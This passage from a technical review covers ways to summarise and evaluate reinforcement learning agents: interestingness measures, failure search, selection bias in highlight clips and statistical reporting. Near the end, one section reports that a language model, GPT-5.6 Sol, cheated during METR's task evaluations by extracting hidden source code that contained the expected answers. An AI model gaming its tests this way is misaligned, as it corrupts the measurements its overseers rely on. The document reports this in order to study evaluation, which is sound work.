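Huang and colleagues treat taking over as having no cost and assume that the human will do better than the agent. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, drop both assumptions. In their setting, a person can interrupt the agent at any step and control it for $h$ steps, at a cost $c$. Suppose 60 more points would be earned if the agent were left alone and 75 if the person took over for $h$ steps. Taking over is then worthwhile if $c$ is 10 but not if it is 20. The person needs some idea of how the agent would act to do this calculation, which the summary has to supply.

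Menkes and colleagues propose three ways to score a summary, and tested one of them on people. For each candidate summary, they train a model to predict the agent's actions from the examples in the summary. They then test the model on $N$ decisions from other recordings. If $q_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the action the agent took in decision $i$, the summary's score is the average logarithm of these probabilities:

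$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln q_i.$$

The score is about −0.11 if the model gives a probability of 0.9 to every action the agent took, and about −1.39 if it gives each one 0.25. There are too many possible summaries to score them all, so a genetic algorithm repeatedly combines parts of the best ones found so far.

The test used a car on a simulated four-lane highway. A well-trained policy drove the car in three lanes, and a crude policy that only accelerated or only slowed down drove it in the leftmost lane. Participants watched five episodes, chosen to give either a high or a low score. They then answered ten questions, each of which showed two paused scenes and asked in which one they would take control. Only the five questions that had a correct answer counted.

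Among the 160 participants, those who saw the high-scoring summary did better (p = 0.02) and were more likely to recognise that the car needed help in the left lane. This is probably because a high-scoring summary has to include examples from that lane, since a model can't predict the crude policy's actions without them.

The study compared the method only with a low-scoring summary, so it doesn't establish that the method is better than critical states, HIGHLIGHTS or random episodes. Participants also had to take over in one scene of each pair, so they never decided whether intervening was worthwhile. The score gives equal weight to predicting common behaviour and predicting dangerous behaviour. Menkes and colleagues point out that a car changing lanes needlessly on an empty road makes little difference to the person supervising it.

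In their pilot study, participants tried to identify which of several agents with different driving styles they had seen in a summary. If the summary contained a collision, they tended to choose an agent that collided, whatever its speed or lane changes. People who saw a single incorrect action in Pong also reacted strongly to it. A summary meant to teach a supervisor when to intervene has to include failures, but a crash may keep her from noticing the driving that led to it.

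## Finding moments of uncertainty, rarity and failure

Critical states are moments when an agent is sure of its choice. A supervisor also needs to know when the agent is unsure, which situations it has hardly met and where it fails. Sequeira and Gervasio built a framework that finds several such types of moment in the records an agent keeps while it learns and plays. They call each type an *interestingness element*.

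### What the agent records

Most of the records are counts. The agent counts how often it visited a state, $n(s)$, how often it took an action there, $n(s,a)$, and how often that action led to a particular next state, $n(s,a,s')$. Dividing the last two gives an estimate of the transition probability:

$$\hat{P}(s'|s,a) = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,a)}.$$

If a frog jumped north 200 times from one state and reached a particular next state 150 times, the estimated probability of reaching that next state is 0.75. The framework also uses the agent's Q-values and takes the highest one in a state as the state's value, $V(s)$.

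Counting visits to each state works in this version of Frogger because there are few possible states. A state records only what lies in each of four directions: nothing, water, a car, a log, a lilypad or the edge of the screen. This gives at most $6^4 = 1{,}296$ states, so the agent often returns to the same ones. For an agent that reads whole screen images, almost every state would have a count of one.

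The first two elements are the most and least visited states. Frequently visited states show the agent's routine. A low count is harder to interpret because the agent may not have explored that part of the game, the situation may be rare, or the agent may have died there early on and learned to stay away.

Sequeira and Gervasio took their counts from 4,000 games, half of them played during training, because training games show what the agent found hard to learn. They took the video clips only from the 2,000 games played after training, so that viewers would not see mistakes caused by exploration.

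### Low points, high points and the path between them

Two more elements compare a state's value with the values of the states that have followed it. A state is a *local minimum* if none of them has a lower value, and a *local maximum* if none has a higher one. For example, a state with a value of 300 is a local minimum if the states that followed it had values of 350, 420 and 900, a local maximum if they had values of 100 and 250, and neither if they had values of 100 and 900.

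A minimum shows the agent in trouble, and a maximum usually shows it succeeding. But a state with only one recorded successor always counts as one or the other, because that successor can't be both better and worse. Some of the extremes may therefore be states the agent has little experience of.

The last element is the likely path from a minimum to a maximum, which shows how the agent gets out of trouble. The framework joins all the recorded transitions into a graph and searches it with a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes. The probability of each step is the chance that the agent picks the action, multiplied by the chance that the action leads to the next state. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the step has a probability of 0.72, and a path of three such steps has a probability of about 0.37. (The paper's formula adds the steps instead of multiplying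 them, which would give an impossible probability of 2.16.)

To choose among several maxima, the framework multiplies each path's probability by the value of its end state and chooses the one with the highest product. For example, a path with probability 0.37 to a state with a value of 4,000 ranks above one with probability 0.2 to a state with a value of 5,000.

This rule wrongly favours less likely paths when state values are negative. A state worth −100 scores −50 if the path to it has a probability of 0.5, but −10 if the probability is 0.1. The problem could affect the Frogger agent with the huge penalty for dying in the river, because that agent never learned to reach a lilypad, which is the only way to earn a positive reward.

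### Measuring how evenly an agent chooses

To find the states where an agent is certain or uncertain what to do, Sequeira and Gervasio use *evenness*, which is the entropy of the action probabilities divided by the logarithm of the number of actions $N$:

$$\xi(s) = \frac{-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\ln \pi(a|s)}{\ln N}.$$

The division puts every state on a scale from 0 to 1. With four equally likely actions, the entropy is $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$ and the evenness is 1. With probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.168, and dividing by 1.386 gives an evenness of about 0.12.

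The probabilities in the Frogger study came from the counts, $n(s,a)/n(s)$, so they include choices made during training. Two of the three agents began with every Q-value set to 5,000, which encouraged them to try untried actions. If such an agent visited a state only four times and tried each move once, the evenness is 1, even if the agent has since learned what to do there. The counts thus partly measure how hard a state was to learn, which Sequeira and Gervasio consider an advantage. To measure only the agent's current uncertainty, a developer could compute evenness from the policy's probabilities, if it has them, or from rescaled Q-values.

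### Why an agent's choices may be even

Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that an uncertain agent may need help or more training. Whether it does depends on the reason for the uncertainty. Imagine a delivery robot at different crossings, each with four corridors:

| Crossing | Visits | Evenness of choices | Would more training help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four corridors are equally good | 4,000 | 1 | No, because the choice doesn't matter |
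| The robot has tried each corridor once | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Each corridor has a door that is locked at random half the time | 4,000 | 1 | No, because the robot already knows the odds |
| The robot prefers the left corridor, where someone has since fitted a glass door that its sensors miss | 4,000 | 0.12 | Only with better sensors |

Evenness is the same at the first three crossings, although the robot needs more training at only one of them. The number of visits identifies the unfamiliar crossing, but identifying the random doors requires a record of what happened after each choice. Sequeira and Gervasio therefore also apply the evenness formula to the next states, using $\hat{P}(s'|s,a)$ in place of the action probabilities. A door that is open half the time has two equally likely outcomes, so its evenness is 1, while a corridor that always leads to the same place has an evenness of 0.

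However, after a single try, the observed outcome has an estimated probability of 1, so the evenness is 0 and the unfamiliar crossing looks perfectly predictable. This measure is therefore meaningful only for actions the agent has tried many times.

A world can also look unpredictable because the agent sees too little of it. A Frogger agent sees cars only within a limited distance, so it can't distinguish a clear road from one where a car is about to come into view. The same action in what looks like the same state sometimes ends in a collision and sometimes doesn't. A player who saw the whole screen could often predict the outcome, so better perception would help here, though it wouldn't help with a truly random door.

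The robot has visited the crossing at the glass door thousands of times, strongly prefers one corridor, and has no record of that corridor failing. A summary of its uncertain moments would therefore leave this crossing out.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Visit counts are of little use when states almost never repeat. An alternative is to train an ensemble of several value networks on the same task from different random starting points, often on different samples of the data. The networks' estimates tend to converge where they have plenty of experience and spread apart where they have little, because there the estimates depend more on chance differences in training.

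Suppose five networks estimate the value of turning left at two of the crossings:

| Crossing | Five estimates | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly locked doors, 4,000 visits | 510, 495, 505, 490, 500 | 500 | 7 |
| Unfamiliar crossing, 4 visits | 900, 120, 640, 300, 540 | 500 | 270 |

A single network that learned only the mean would value the two turns equally. Disagreement among the ensemble's five networks distinguishes inexperience from chance, because all five can learn that a random door is worth 500 on average, even though no single attempt earns 500.

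Disagreement between the networks won't reveal a blind spot they all share. None of the five has data about the glass door, so they will all be confident and wrong. An ensemble also takes several times as much computation to train, and a buyer can't easily add one to a finished agent. Some disagreements don't matter, because they don't affect what the agent does. If the networks disagree about the left corridor but all value another corridor at 5,000, the robot will go to that one whatever the left corridor is worth.

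### Measures for neural networks

In *IxDRL*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2023) extended their analysis to deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks replace the tables of states and Q-values. The toolkit scores every moment of a recording from −1 to 1 on each of several measures, instead of searching the records for special states. The scores use only information available up to that moment, so an operator could also monitor them while the agent is working.

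| Measure | Calculation | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The state's estimated value, rescaled | How close the agent is to its goal |
| Goal conduciveness | The slope of the value over the latest steps | Sudden progress or setbacks |
| Confidence | $1 - 2\xi$, using the policy's own probabilities | Hesitation |
| Incongruity | $r_t + \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$, divided by the range of rewards | Results that differ from what the agent expected |
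| Riskiness | Highest minus lowest Q-value, or the gap between the two highest action probabilities if there are no Q-values | Moments when a wrong action would be costly |
| Stochasticity | The spread of the returns that the agent predicts for each action | Chance in the environment |

An evenness of 0.12 gives a confidence of 0.76. Incongruity can reveal a confident mistake that evenness does not, but only after the mistake happens. If the robot expects 500 points, then hits the glass door, earns nothing and now expects 200, the incongruity is −300 before rescaling (with $\gamma = 1$).

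Two of the formulas can give misleading scores. Sequeira and Gervasio hope that riskiness will pick out states with one particularly bad action. But if three actions have a probability of 0.33 each and the bad one has 0.01, the two highest probabilities are equal, so the riskiness is −1, the lowest possible score. Stochasticity, as the paper defines it, is highest when the predicted returns are spread evenly over their whole range, and falls to −1 when half of them lie at each extreme. A door that leads to either the best or the worst possible return with equal probability would therefore score the same as one that always leads to the same return.

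An earlier version, *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), applied all these measures except stochasticity to an agent that fights battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Grouping the recordings by their scores alone revealed different behaviours that the agent used under different conditions. The 2023 paper added a simulated robot, Hopper, and the Atari game Breakout. Both studies were computational, so they do not show whether the scores help people judge an agent.

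Newer research has not settled on uncertainty as the best guide either. In 2025, *Know your Trajectory* favoured a state's value over entropy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* selected papers only up to 2024, so it gives little help in judging later work.

### Which steps decided the result

All the measures so far depend on the agent's choices or its own estimates. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) instead looks for the time steps that best predict the result of an episode. The method needs only recordings of states, actions and rewards, so it also works when the agent's Q-values are unavailable.

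1. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, converts each step of an episode into a list of numbers.
2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs, turns each list into a single number $f_t$. It takes into account similarities both between steps and between whole episodes.
3. A linear model predicts the final reward as $y = \sum_t w_t f_t$, and the weights $w_t$ indicate which steps matter.

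For example, if three steps have $f$-values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 and weights of 1, 5 and 0.5, they contribute 0.2, 4.5 and 0.05 to the prediction. The second step accounts for nearly all of it.

In the basic version, the weights are the same for every episode, so step 30 has the same weight whether or not the agent is in danger. Guo and colleagues adapt the explanation to a particular episode by adding the steps most strongly correlated with the important ones. They also describe a version in which a small network sets the weights for each episode.

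A step can predict defeat without causing it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. By then its paddle was out of position, so the mistake may have come earlier. HIGHLIGHTS, by contrast, tends to leave out positions where every move is hopeless.

To test whether the chosen steps affect the result, Guo and colleagues replayed each episode up to the longest unbroken run of important steps, replaced the actions in that run with random ones and let the agent finish the game. If the run takes up a share $p_l$ of the episode and the final reward changes by a share $p_d$ of the largest possible change, the score is

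$$\ln p_l - \ln p_d.$$

Lower scores are better. For example, if random actions during 5% of an episode change the reward by half the maximum, the score is about −2.3. EDGE did better than the other explanation methods in Pong and in two simulated contests between robots.

In a second test, the researchers found the 30 steps that most often mattered in 2,000 won games, then made the agent act randomly at those steps in new games. Its win rate in Pong fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 30 for the next-best method. In the two robot contests it fell by 35 and 43 points, only one or two points more than with the next-best method. The published comparison doesn't include 30 steps picked at random, so it is unclear how much random actions at any 30 steps would have lowered the win rate.

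Repairing the agent was harder. Guo and colleagues replayed lost games with random actions at the important steps and saved the actions that led to a win. The agent then used these actions whenever it reached nearly the same state, which raised the win rates by only 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points.

### Generating situations that an agent handles badly

EDGE can explain a failure only if the recordings contain one. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) instead generate new images of situations and check how the agent values them.

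They first recorded 10,000 frames of the agent acting, with 10% of its actions chosen at random. On these frames they trained a generator, a network that compresses each image to 100 numbers and reconstructs it. The training gave extra weight to details the agent relies on, such as the ball in Pong, and favoured reconstructions that made the agent respond as it did to the original image. A search then adjusts the 100 numbers until the generator produces an image that meets a chosen goal. The goal can be a state where even the best action has a low Q-value, or one with a large difference between the highest and lowest Q-values, which HIGHLIGHTS uses to select moments from recordings.

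The search needs a smooth function to follow, so it replaces the highest Q-value with a weighted average that favours high values:

$$\frac{\sum_i q_i e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}.$$

With Q-values of 3 and 1 and $\beta = 2$, this gives 2.96, close to the true maximum of 3.

In Seaquest, a game in which a submarine has to surface for oxygen, Rupprecht and colleagues generated states where the agent gave a chosen action a high value. Whichever action they chose, many of the images showed very little oxygen, although surfacing was the only sensible action in that situation. This suggested that the agent hadn't learned when to surface. When they watched it play, it died mostly from suffocation, not collisions. They acknowledge that someone could have found the flaw by going through the 10,000 recorded frames, but looking at a handful of generated images is much easier.

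They also trained a simulated car among pedestrians who crossed only when it was safe. The 16 generated images of situations the agent rated as bad included red lights and other cars, but none showed the car about to hit a person. In a second environment, where pedestrians looked at their phones and ignored the traffic, the car ran people over.

The second test was essential because the missing images have another possible explanation. The generator had learned from drives in which nobody stepped in front of the car, so it may have been unable to produce such a scene. It can make new images, as 73% of the generated driving images differed from the nearest training image in more than a fifth of their pixels. But an image can differ that much by rearranging familiar objects, without showing a new kind of danger.

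The quality of the images also varies by game. An agent that played Pong from reconstructed images scored 14, the same as with the original images, but in Q*bert the score fell from 64 to 31. In games like Q*bert, some apparent weaknesses in the agent could come from the generator.

### Searching for rare failures

Before the work on generated images, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to find failures by running the agent itself. One of the agents tested, a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. If a summary were drawn from 50 episodes, the chance that any of them included a fall would be about 1 in 2,200.

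An agent that hardly ever fails provides very few examples for a program learning to predict which starting conditions are dangerous. Uesato and colleagues therefore used the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which the training process had already recorded. A network learns from these failures to estimate $f(x)$, the probability of failure for a starting condition $x$, such as the shape of a racetrack or the humanoid's initial pose. The search draws a batch of starting conditions, runs the agent on the one with the highest estimate, and repeats until the agent fails.

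The table shows the median results for five agents in each task:

| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes, guided search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving without hitting a wall | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid standing | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

Each reduction is the median of the five agents' individual ratios, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the other two columns. For the humanoid, the expected search time dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures in training took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. One agent had learned to handle all of those conditions but still fell from others.

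A search that concentrates on dangerous starts exaggerates how often the agent fails. To correct for this, Uesato and colleagues accept each randomly drawn start $x$ with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the estimated risk of failure, and weight each failure in inverse proportion to that probability. A start with an estimated risk of 0.04 has a 20% chance of acceptance, and one with a risk of 0.0004 has a 2% chance. The riskier start is therefore ten times as likely to be accepted, but a failure from it counts a tenth as much. Highlights are not weighted this way, so they can exaggerate how often an agent fails.

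This method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. Random testing needed 510,000, which is more episodes than the agent was trained on.

The method also helps to compare agents. Uesato and colleagues tried to find the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid, taken from different stages of training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 had never fallen, so random testing could not distinguish among them. The guided method picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing picked.

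These gains depend on the final agent failing in ways similar to its earlier versions. If it has developed a new weakness, the predictor may assign a low risk to the situations that expose it, and the search will rarely try them. The search is also limited to starting conditions that the designers included in the environment. It could find a rare racetrack that makes a car crash, but if every simulated pedestrian waits for a gap in the traffic, it would never try one who steps out in front of a car.

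## What a selection of successes leaves out

Finding an agent's rare failures takes a deliberate search, whereas almost any agent can supply a few successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of its episodes. Its developer records 50 episodes and shows viewers five of the successful ones. If the episodes are independent, the chance that the recordings contain at least five successes is

$$P(X \ge 5) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{4} \binom{50}{i}\, 0.2^i\, 0.8^{50-i}.$$

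The chance of four or fewer successes is about 1.85%, so the developer will have enough successes to fill the summary about 98% of the time.

A developer choosing five successes from an agent's recorded episodes can almost always find them if the agent succeeds in 90% of episodes, and nearly as often if it succeeds in 20%. The better agent is only about 1.02 times as likely to produce five successes, so the viewer can learn almost nothing from the summary about which agent they are watching. If the developer had drawn five episodes at random, five successes would be very strong evidence, because their probability is 0.59 for the better agent ($0.9^5$) and 0.0003 for the weaker one ($0.2^5$), a ratio of about 1,800. The viewer might see the same five clips in both cases, so they need to know how the clips were selected to judge what they show.

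Recording more episodes lets even a very poor agent fill the summary:

| Success rate | At least five successes in 50 episodes | In 200 episodes | In 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 57% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Recording more games also improves an agent's best clips, even if the agent itself doesn't change. If an agent's scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 500, its best game out of ten scores about 2,770 on average. Its best out of 50 scores about 3,120, and its best out of 1,000 about 3,620. A stronger agent with a mean of 2,300 and the same standard deviation scores about 3,070 on average in its best game out of ten, so it could look worse than the weaker agent if that agent was recorded for 50 games.

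*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes the same error in published scores. Running an algorithm $N$ times and reporting the best result measures a different algorithm, one that performs $N$ runs and selects the best. For example, the reported score for a method called CURL was its best over ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older method, DER, in the same way, it scored far higher than CURL.

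The same argument applies to failures. A critic who wants five failures from an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 57% chance of finding them in 50 episodes, and is almost certain to find them in 200. If an editor chose the proportions, a summary with three successes and two failures doesn't reveal the success rate either.

Selected successes still carry some information. One success refutes the claim that an agent can't do a task at all. The clips also show *how* an agent succeeds, and a better agent may succeed more smoothly or in harder situations. Viewers in the Pac-Man experiments could use such differences to compare the agents.

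### Eleven selections from the same three agents

Sequeira and Gervasio tested how the choice of clips affects what people conclude about an agent. They recruited 82 people on Mechanical Turk and kept 77, excluding those who did badly on a quiz about Frogger or finished the survey in less than six minutes. The participants judged three agents:

| Agent | Design | Average level reached | Lives lost per game, out of three |
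|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Vision range adjusted for good performance | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| Far-sighted | Sees cars from two to three times as far away | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Water-fearing | Excessive penalty for dying in the river | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The far-sighted agent performed worse because it could see further. It crossed the road so cautiously that it often ran out of moves, which accounted for 3,027 of the 4,326 lives it lost.

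The researchers made eleven kinds of summary for each agent. Six kinds showed four clips of one type of moment: favourable, adverse, certain, uncertain, frequent or rare. Three kinds paired opposite types, with two clips of each. One kind had six clips, one of every type, and the last was a single longer clip of the agent going from an adverse moment to a favourable one. The other clips each lasted about five seconds.

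Each participant saw six of the eleven kinds of summary, chosen at random. For each kind, they watched videos of the three agents side by side, with the level and score hidden. The instructions called the agents "players" so that participants would think people were playing. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 whether each player could reach advanced levels and whether each needed help to improve. Between 36 and 50 people judged each kind.

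### Measuring whether viewers got the comparison right

To compare the ratings with the truth, Sequeira and Gervasio turned each set of three averages into three shares that add up to 1. For example, the true shares $P$ might be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. They then calculated the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between these and the viewers' shares $Q$:

$$JSD(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}.$$

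The divergence is 0 if the viewers' relative judgements match the truth and 1 if the two sets of shares don't overlap. In the example, viewers who saw no difference between the agents would give each a share of one third, and the divergence would be 0.11. If viewers reversed the order, giving shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, it would be 0.37.

The study compared the ratings for advanced levels with the average level reached, and the ratings for needing help with the average number of lives lost:

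| Clips shown | Divergence for level reached | Divergence for need of help |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Adverse | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Favourable and adverse | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent and rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of every type | 0.52 | 0.24 |
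| Path from adverse to favourable | 0.12 | 0.02 |

No selection gave the best result on both questions. Frequent moments led to a perfect comparison of the levels reached but the worst comparison of who needed help, and rare moments did the opposite.

Showing only favourable moments worked well for the question about help, probably because the agents' best moments were so different. The tuned agent's were on logs facing the lilypads, whereas the water-fearing agent's best moment was on the near side of the river, which it never crossed. Viewers could tell that this agent needed help without seeing it fail. If all three agents had sometimes reached a lilypad, their best moments would have looked more alike, and the sampling argument would have been stronger.

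Viewers who saw only adverse moments compared the agents poorly on both questions, and Sequeira and Gervasio concluded that such moments can make all the agents seem to fail equally. Viewers also underestimated the tuned agent when they saw only its adverse or uncertain moments.

Summaries that combined two opposites avoided the largest errors. None had a divergence above 0.23, while four of the six single-type summaries exceeded that on at least one question. Frequent and rare moments together did best overall, at 0.06 on both questions. But moments of certainty alone did better on both questions than moments of certainty and uncertainty together.

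Sequeira and Gervasio think that combining all six types confused viewers. These viewers were the least confident, and the divergence for level reached was 0.52, although they saw six clips instead of four. The researchers also suggest that viewers underestimated the agents because half of the clips showed rare or difficult situations. That can't be the whole explanation, since half of the clips in the paired summaries did too. Viewers were most confident after seeing the single path from an adverse moment to a favourable one, which did well on both questions. However, confidence did not differ significantly overall across the eleven kinds of summary.

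These figures are better for ranking the selections than for judging how wrong viewers were. Even if every viewer had given the water-fearing agent the top rating for level and the others the bottom one, applying softmax directly to the averages would give a divergence of only about 0.82, so the conversion behind the 0.92 must have magnified the differences. The results also have no margins of error, and the study seems to have used one video per agent for each kind of summary. A different set of four rare moments might have produced a different result.

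### Where an agent needs practice

Participants also marked where each agent needed more practice, choosing from the river, the road, the middle strip of grass and the starting strip. In this task, favourable moments did hide a weakness of the far-sighted agent. The divergence between viewers' answers and the places where it died was 0.47 when they saw favourable moments, 0.08 when they saw adverse moments and 0.03 when they saw both. Favourable moments alone would therefore have been much less useful to someone trying to improve this agent.

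The answer key leaves out lives lost by running out of moves, which is how the far-sighted agent lost 70% of its lives. The key is even less suitable for the water-fearing agent, which never died in the river because it never jumped. Sequeira and Gervasio say this agent has the most difficulty jumping onto logs, but marking the river would lower a viewer's agreement with the key.

A separate result makes viewers seem completely wrong about the water-fearing agent. The researchers rescaled the ratings and the agent's results, treated each as a normal distribution, and measured the *Hellinger distance* between them. This distance also runs from 0 for a match to 1 for no overlap. For this agent it was 0.98 or 0.99 with every kind of summary, on both questions. For two normal distributions with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1, \sigma_2$, the distance $H$ satisfies

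$$H^2 = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}\right).$$

The agent's results have no spread because it stayed on level 1 and lost all three lives in each of the 2,000 test games. As one standard deviation shrinks to zero, the square root also shrinks to zero, and $H$ approaches 1 whatever the means are. If viewers' average rating were exactly right but their ratings had 5,000 times the spread of the agent's results, the distance would still be 0.99. A spread of exactly zero would give a distance of 1, so the calculation presumably used a tiny positive spread.

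The distances of 0.99 therefore come from the agent's constant performance and are not evidence that viewers misjudged it. The comparison between agents is more informative. There, the water-fearing agent was a source of error when viewers saw adverse moments, and on the question about help when they saw frequent ones. The choice of summary also affected this agent's ratings much less (an effect size of 0.07) than the other agents' (0.32 to 0.40). This fits Sequeira and Gervasio's explanation that the agent behaved too monotonously for different selections to show different behaviour.

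### Scores also depend on a rule

A defender of highlights can reply that scores mislead too. A recent example is the June post on OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. METR gives models software tasks and estimates a *50% time horizon*. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

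GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

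The lowest figure puts the model roughly level with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest is equivalent to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

The confidence intervals don't capture this problem, because they account for chance under one scoring rule but not for uncertainty about which rule to use. The interval around 11.3 hours ends at 40, well short of both other estimates. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Three members of the team watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate and tip over the cup when putting it down. Two thought the attempt had failed and one thought it had succeeded.

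So a score needs its rule stated as much as a set of clips does. But selected successes are still no substitute for a score. METR published its counting rules and the result under each, so readers can see how much the choice of rule matters. A viewer shown five successes without the selection rule or the number of attempts cannot correct for the selection. Behaviour also has to be inspected alongside scores, because in this case a count of correct answers would have recorded the cheating as success.

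### What to report beside the clips

Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding measures of overall performance to highlights, along with a short description of what each clip is meant to show. They did not test either addition. The sampling argument gives four things to start with: the success rate, its interval, the number of episodes and the selection rule. Two invented agents show the difference these would make:

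| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Clips | Five successes | Five successes |
| Successes | 10 of 50 episodes (20%) | 45 of 50 episodes (90%) |
| 95% interval for the success rate | 11% to 33% | 79% to 96% |
| Selection rule | The five highest-scoring episodes | The five highest-scoring episodes |

The intervals in the table are *Wilson intervals*. For an observed success rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ independent episodes, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval is

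$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The simpler textbook formula, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, doesn't work when an agent succeeds in every trial. After 20 successes in 20 trials, its interval has zero width, as if failure were impossible. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, recommends Wilson intervals or exact Clopper–Pearson intervals for rates near 0 or 1. The exact method gives a lower limit of 83.2% for 20 successes in 20 trials, so the agent might still fail in one trial out of six. After 50 successes in 50 trials, the failure rate could still be 7%, according to the Wilson intervals in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026).

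Reporting the number of episodes lets readers judge whether a difference between agents could be luck. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two robot policies for flipping and serving a pancake. The first succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts (83%) and the second in 11 of 17 (65%). Assuming at the outset that every success rate was equally likely, they estimated an 11% chance that the second policy was actually better. With the same percentages and ten times as many attempts, that chance would be negligible.

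Smaller differences take far more trials to detect. According to *Physical AI*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% at the 5% significance level requires about 356 independent trials per policy. A simulated agent can easily play that many games, but robot researchers usually compare policies on only 20 to 30 real trials, as *FailBench* (2026) notes. Researchers can save trials by using a test designed to let them check results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to measures more detailed than success or failure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that a gap that takes 80 trials to establish with pass-or-fail results can take 18 with graded scores.

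The episodes also have to cover the conditions the claim is about. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that for a claim about unfamiliar objects, the number of objects matters, not the number of attempts. Similarly, 500 drives along one road are little evidence of how an agent will drive on others. Conditions can also change unnoticed. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. When they retested it from the same starting positions after a laboratory reorganisation, it failed all eight attempts.

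Both agents should be compared on the same episodes, so that neither looks better because it drew easier starting positions. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) tests every policy on the same 100 episodes, which allows episode-by-episode comparison. Highlights could also come from a shared set like this, and both agents would then have the same number of recorded episodes.

### Episodes, training runs and the worst cases

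An interval computed over episodes describes one trained agent, which is what a buyer needs. A researcher who claims that a reward function produces careful drivers also has to train several agents with it, because the careful driving in the clips could be an accident of one training run.

Most researchers reported a single average or median from three to ten training runs. Agarwal and colleagues showed how unreliable comparisons based on so few runs had been. They trained each of five methods 100 times on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see how the results varied. Getting a reliable median took about 50 to 100 runs, more than most projects could run. They recommended reporting confidence intervals, plotting the share of runs above each score, and using the *interquartile mean*, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest.

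More recent work supports the concern about few runs. *CRAX* (2026) trained agents 20 times in each of eight simulated environments. With two runs, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean. This fell to ±40% with three runs and ±22% with five. In two environments, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20, because the first few runs happened to agree. The number of runs needed also depends on the type of interval. In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), detecting a difference between two algorithms took up to 1,000 runs with one type and 30 with another.

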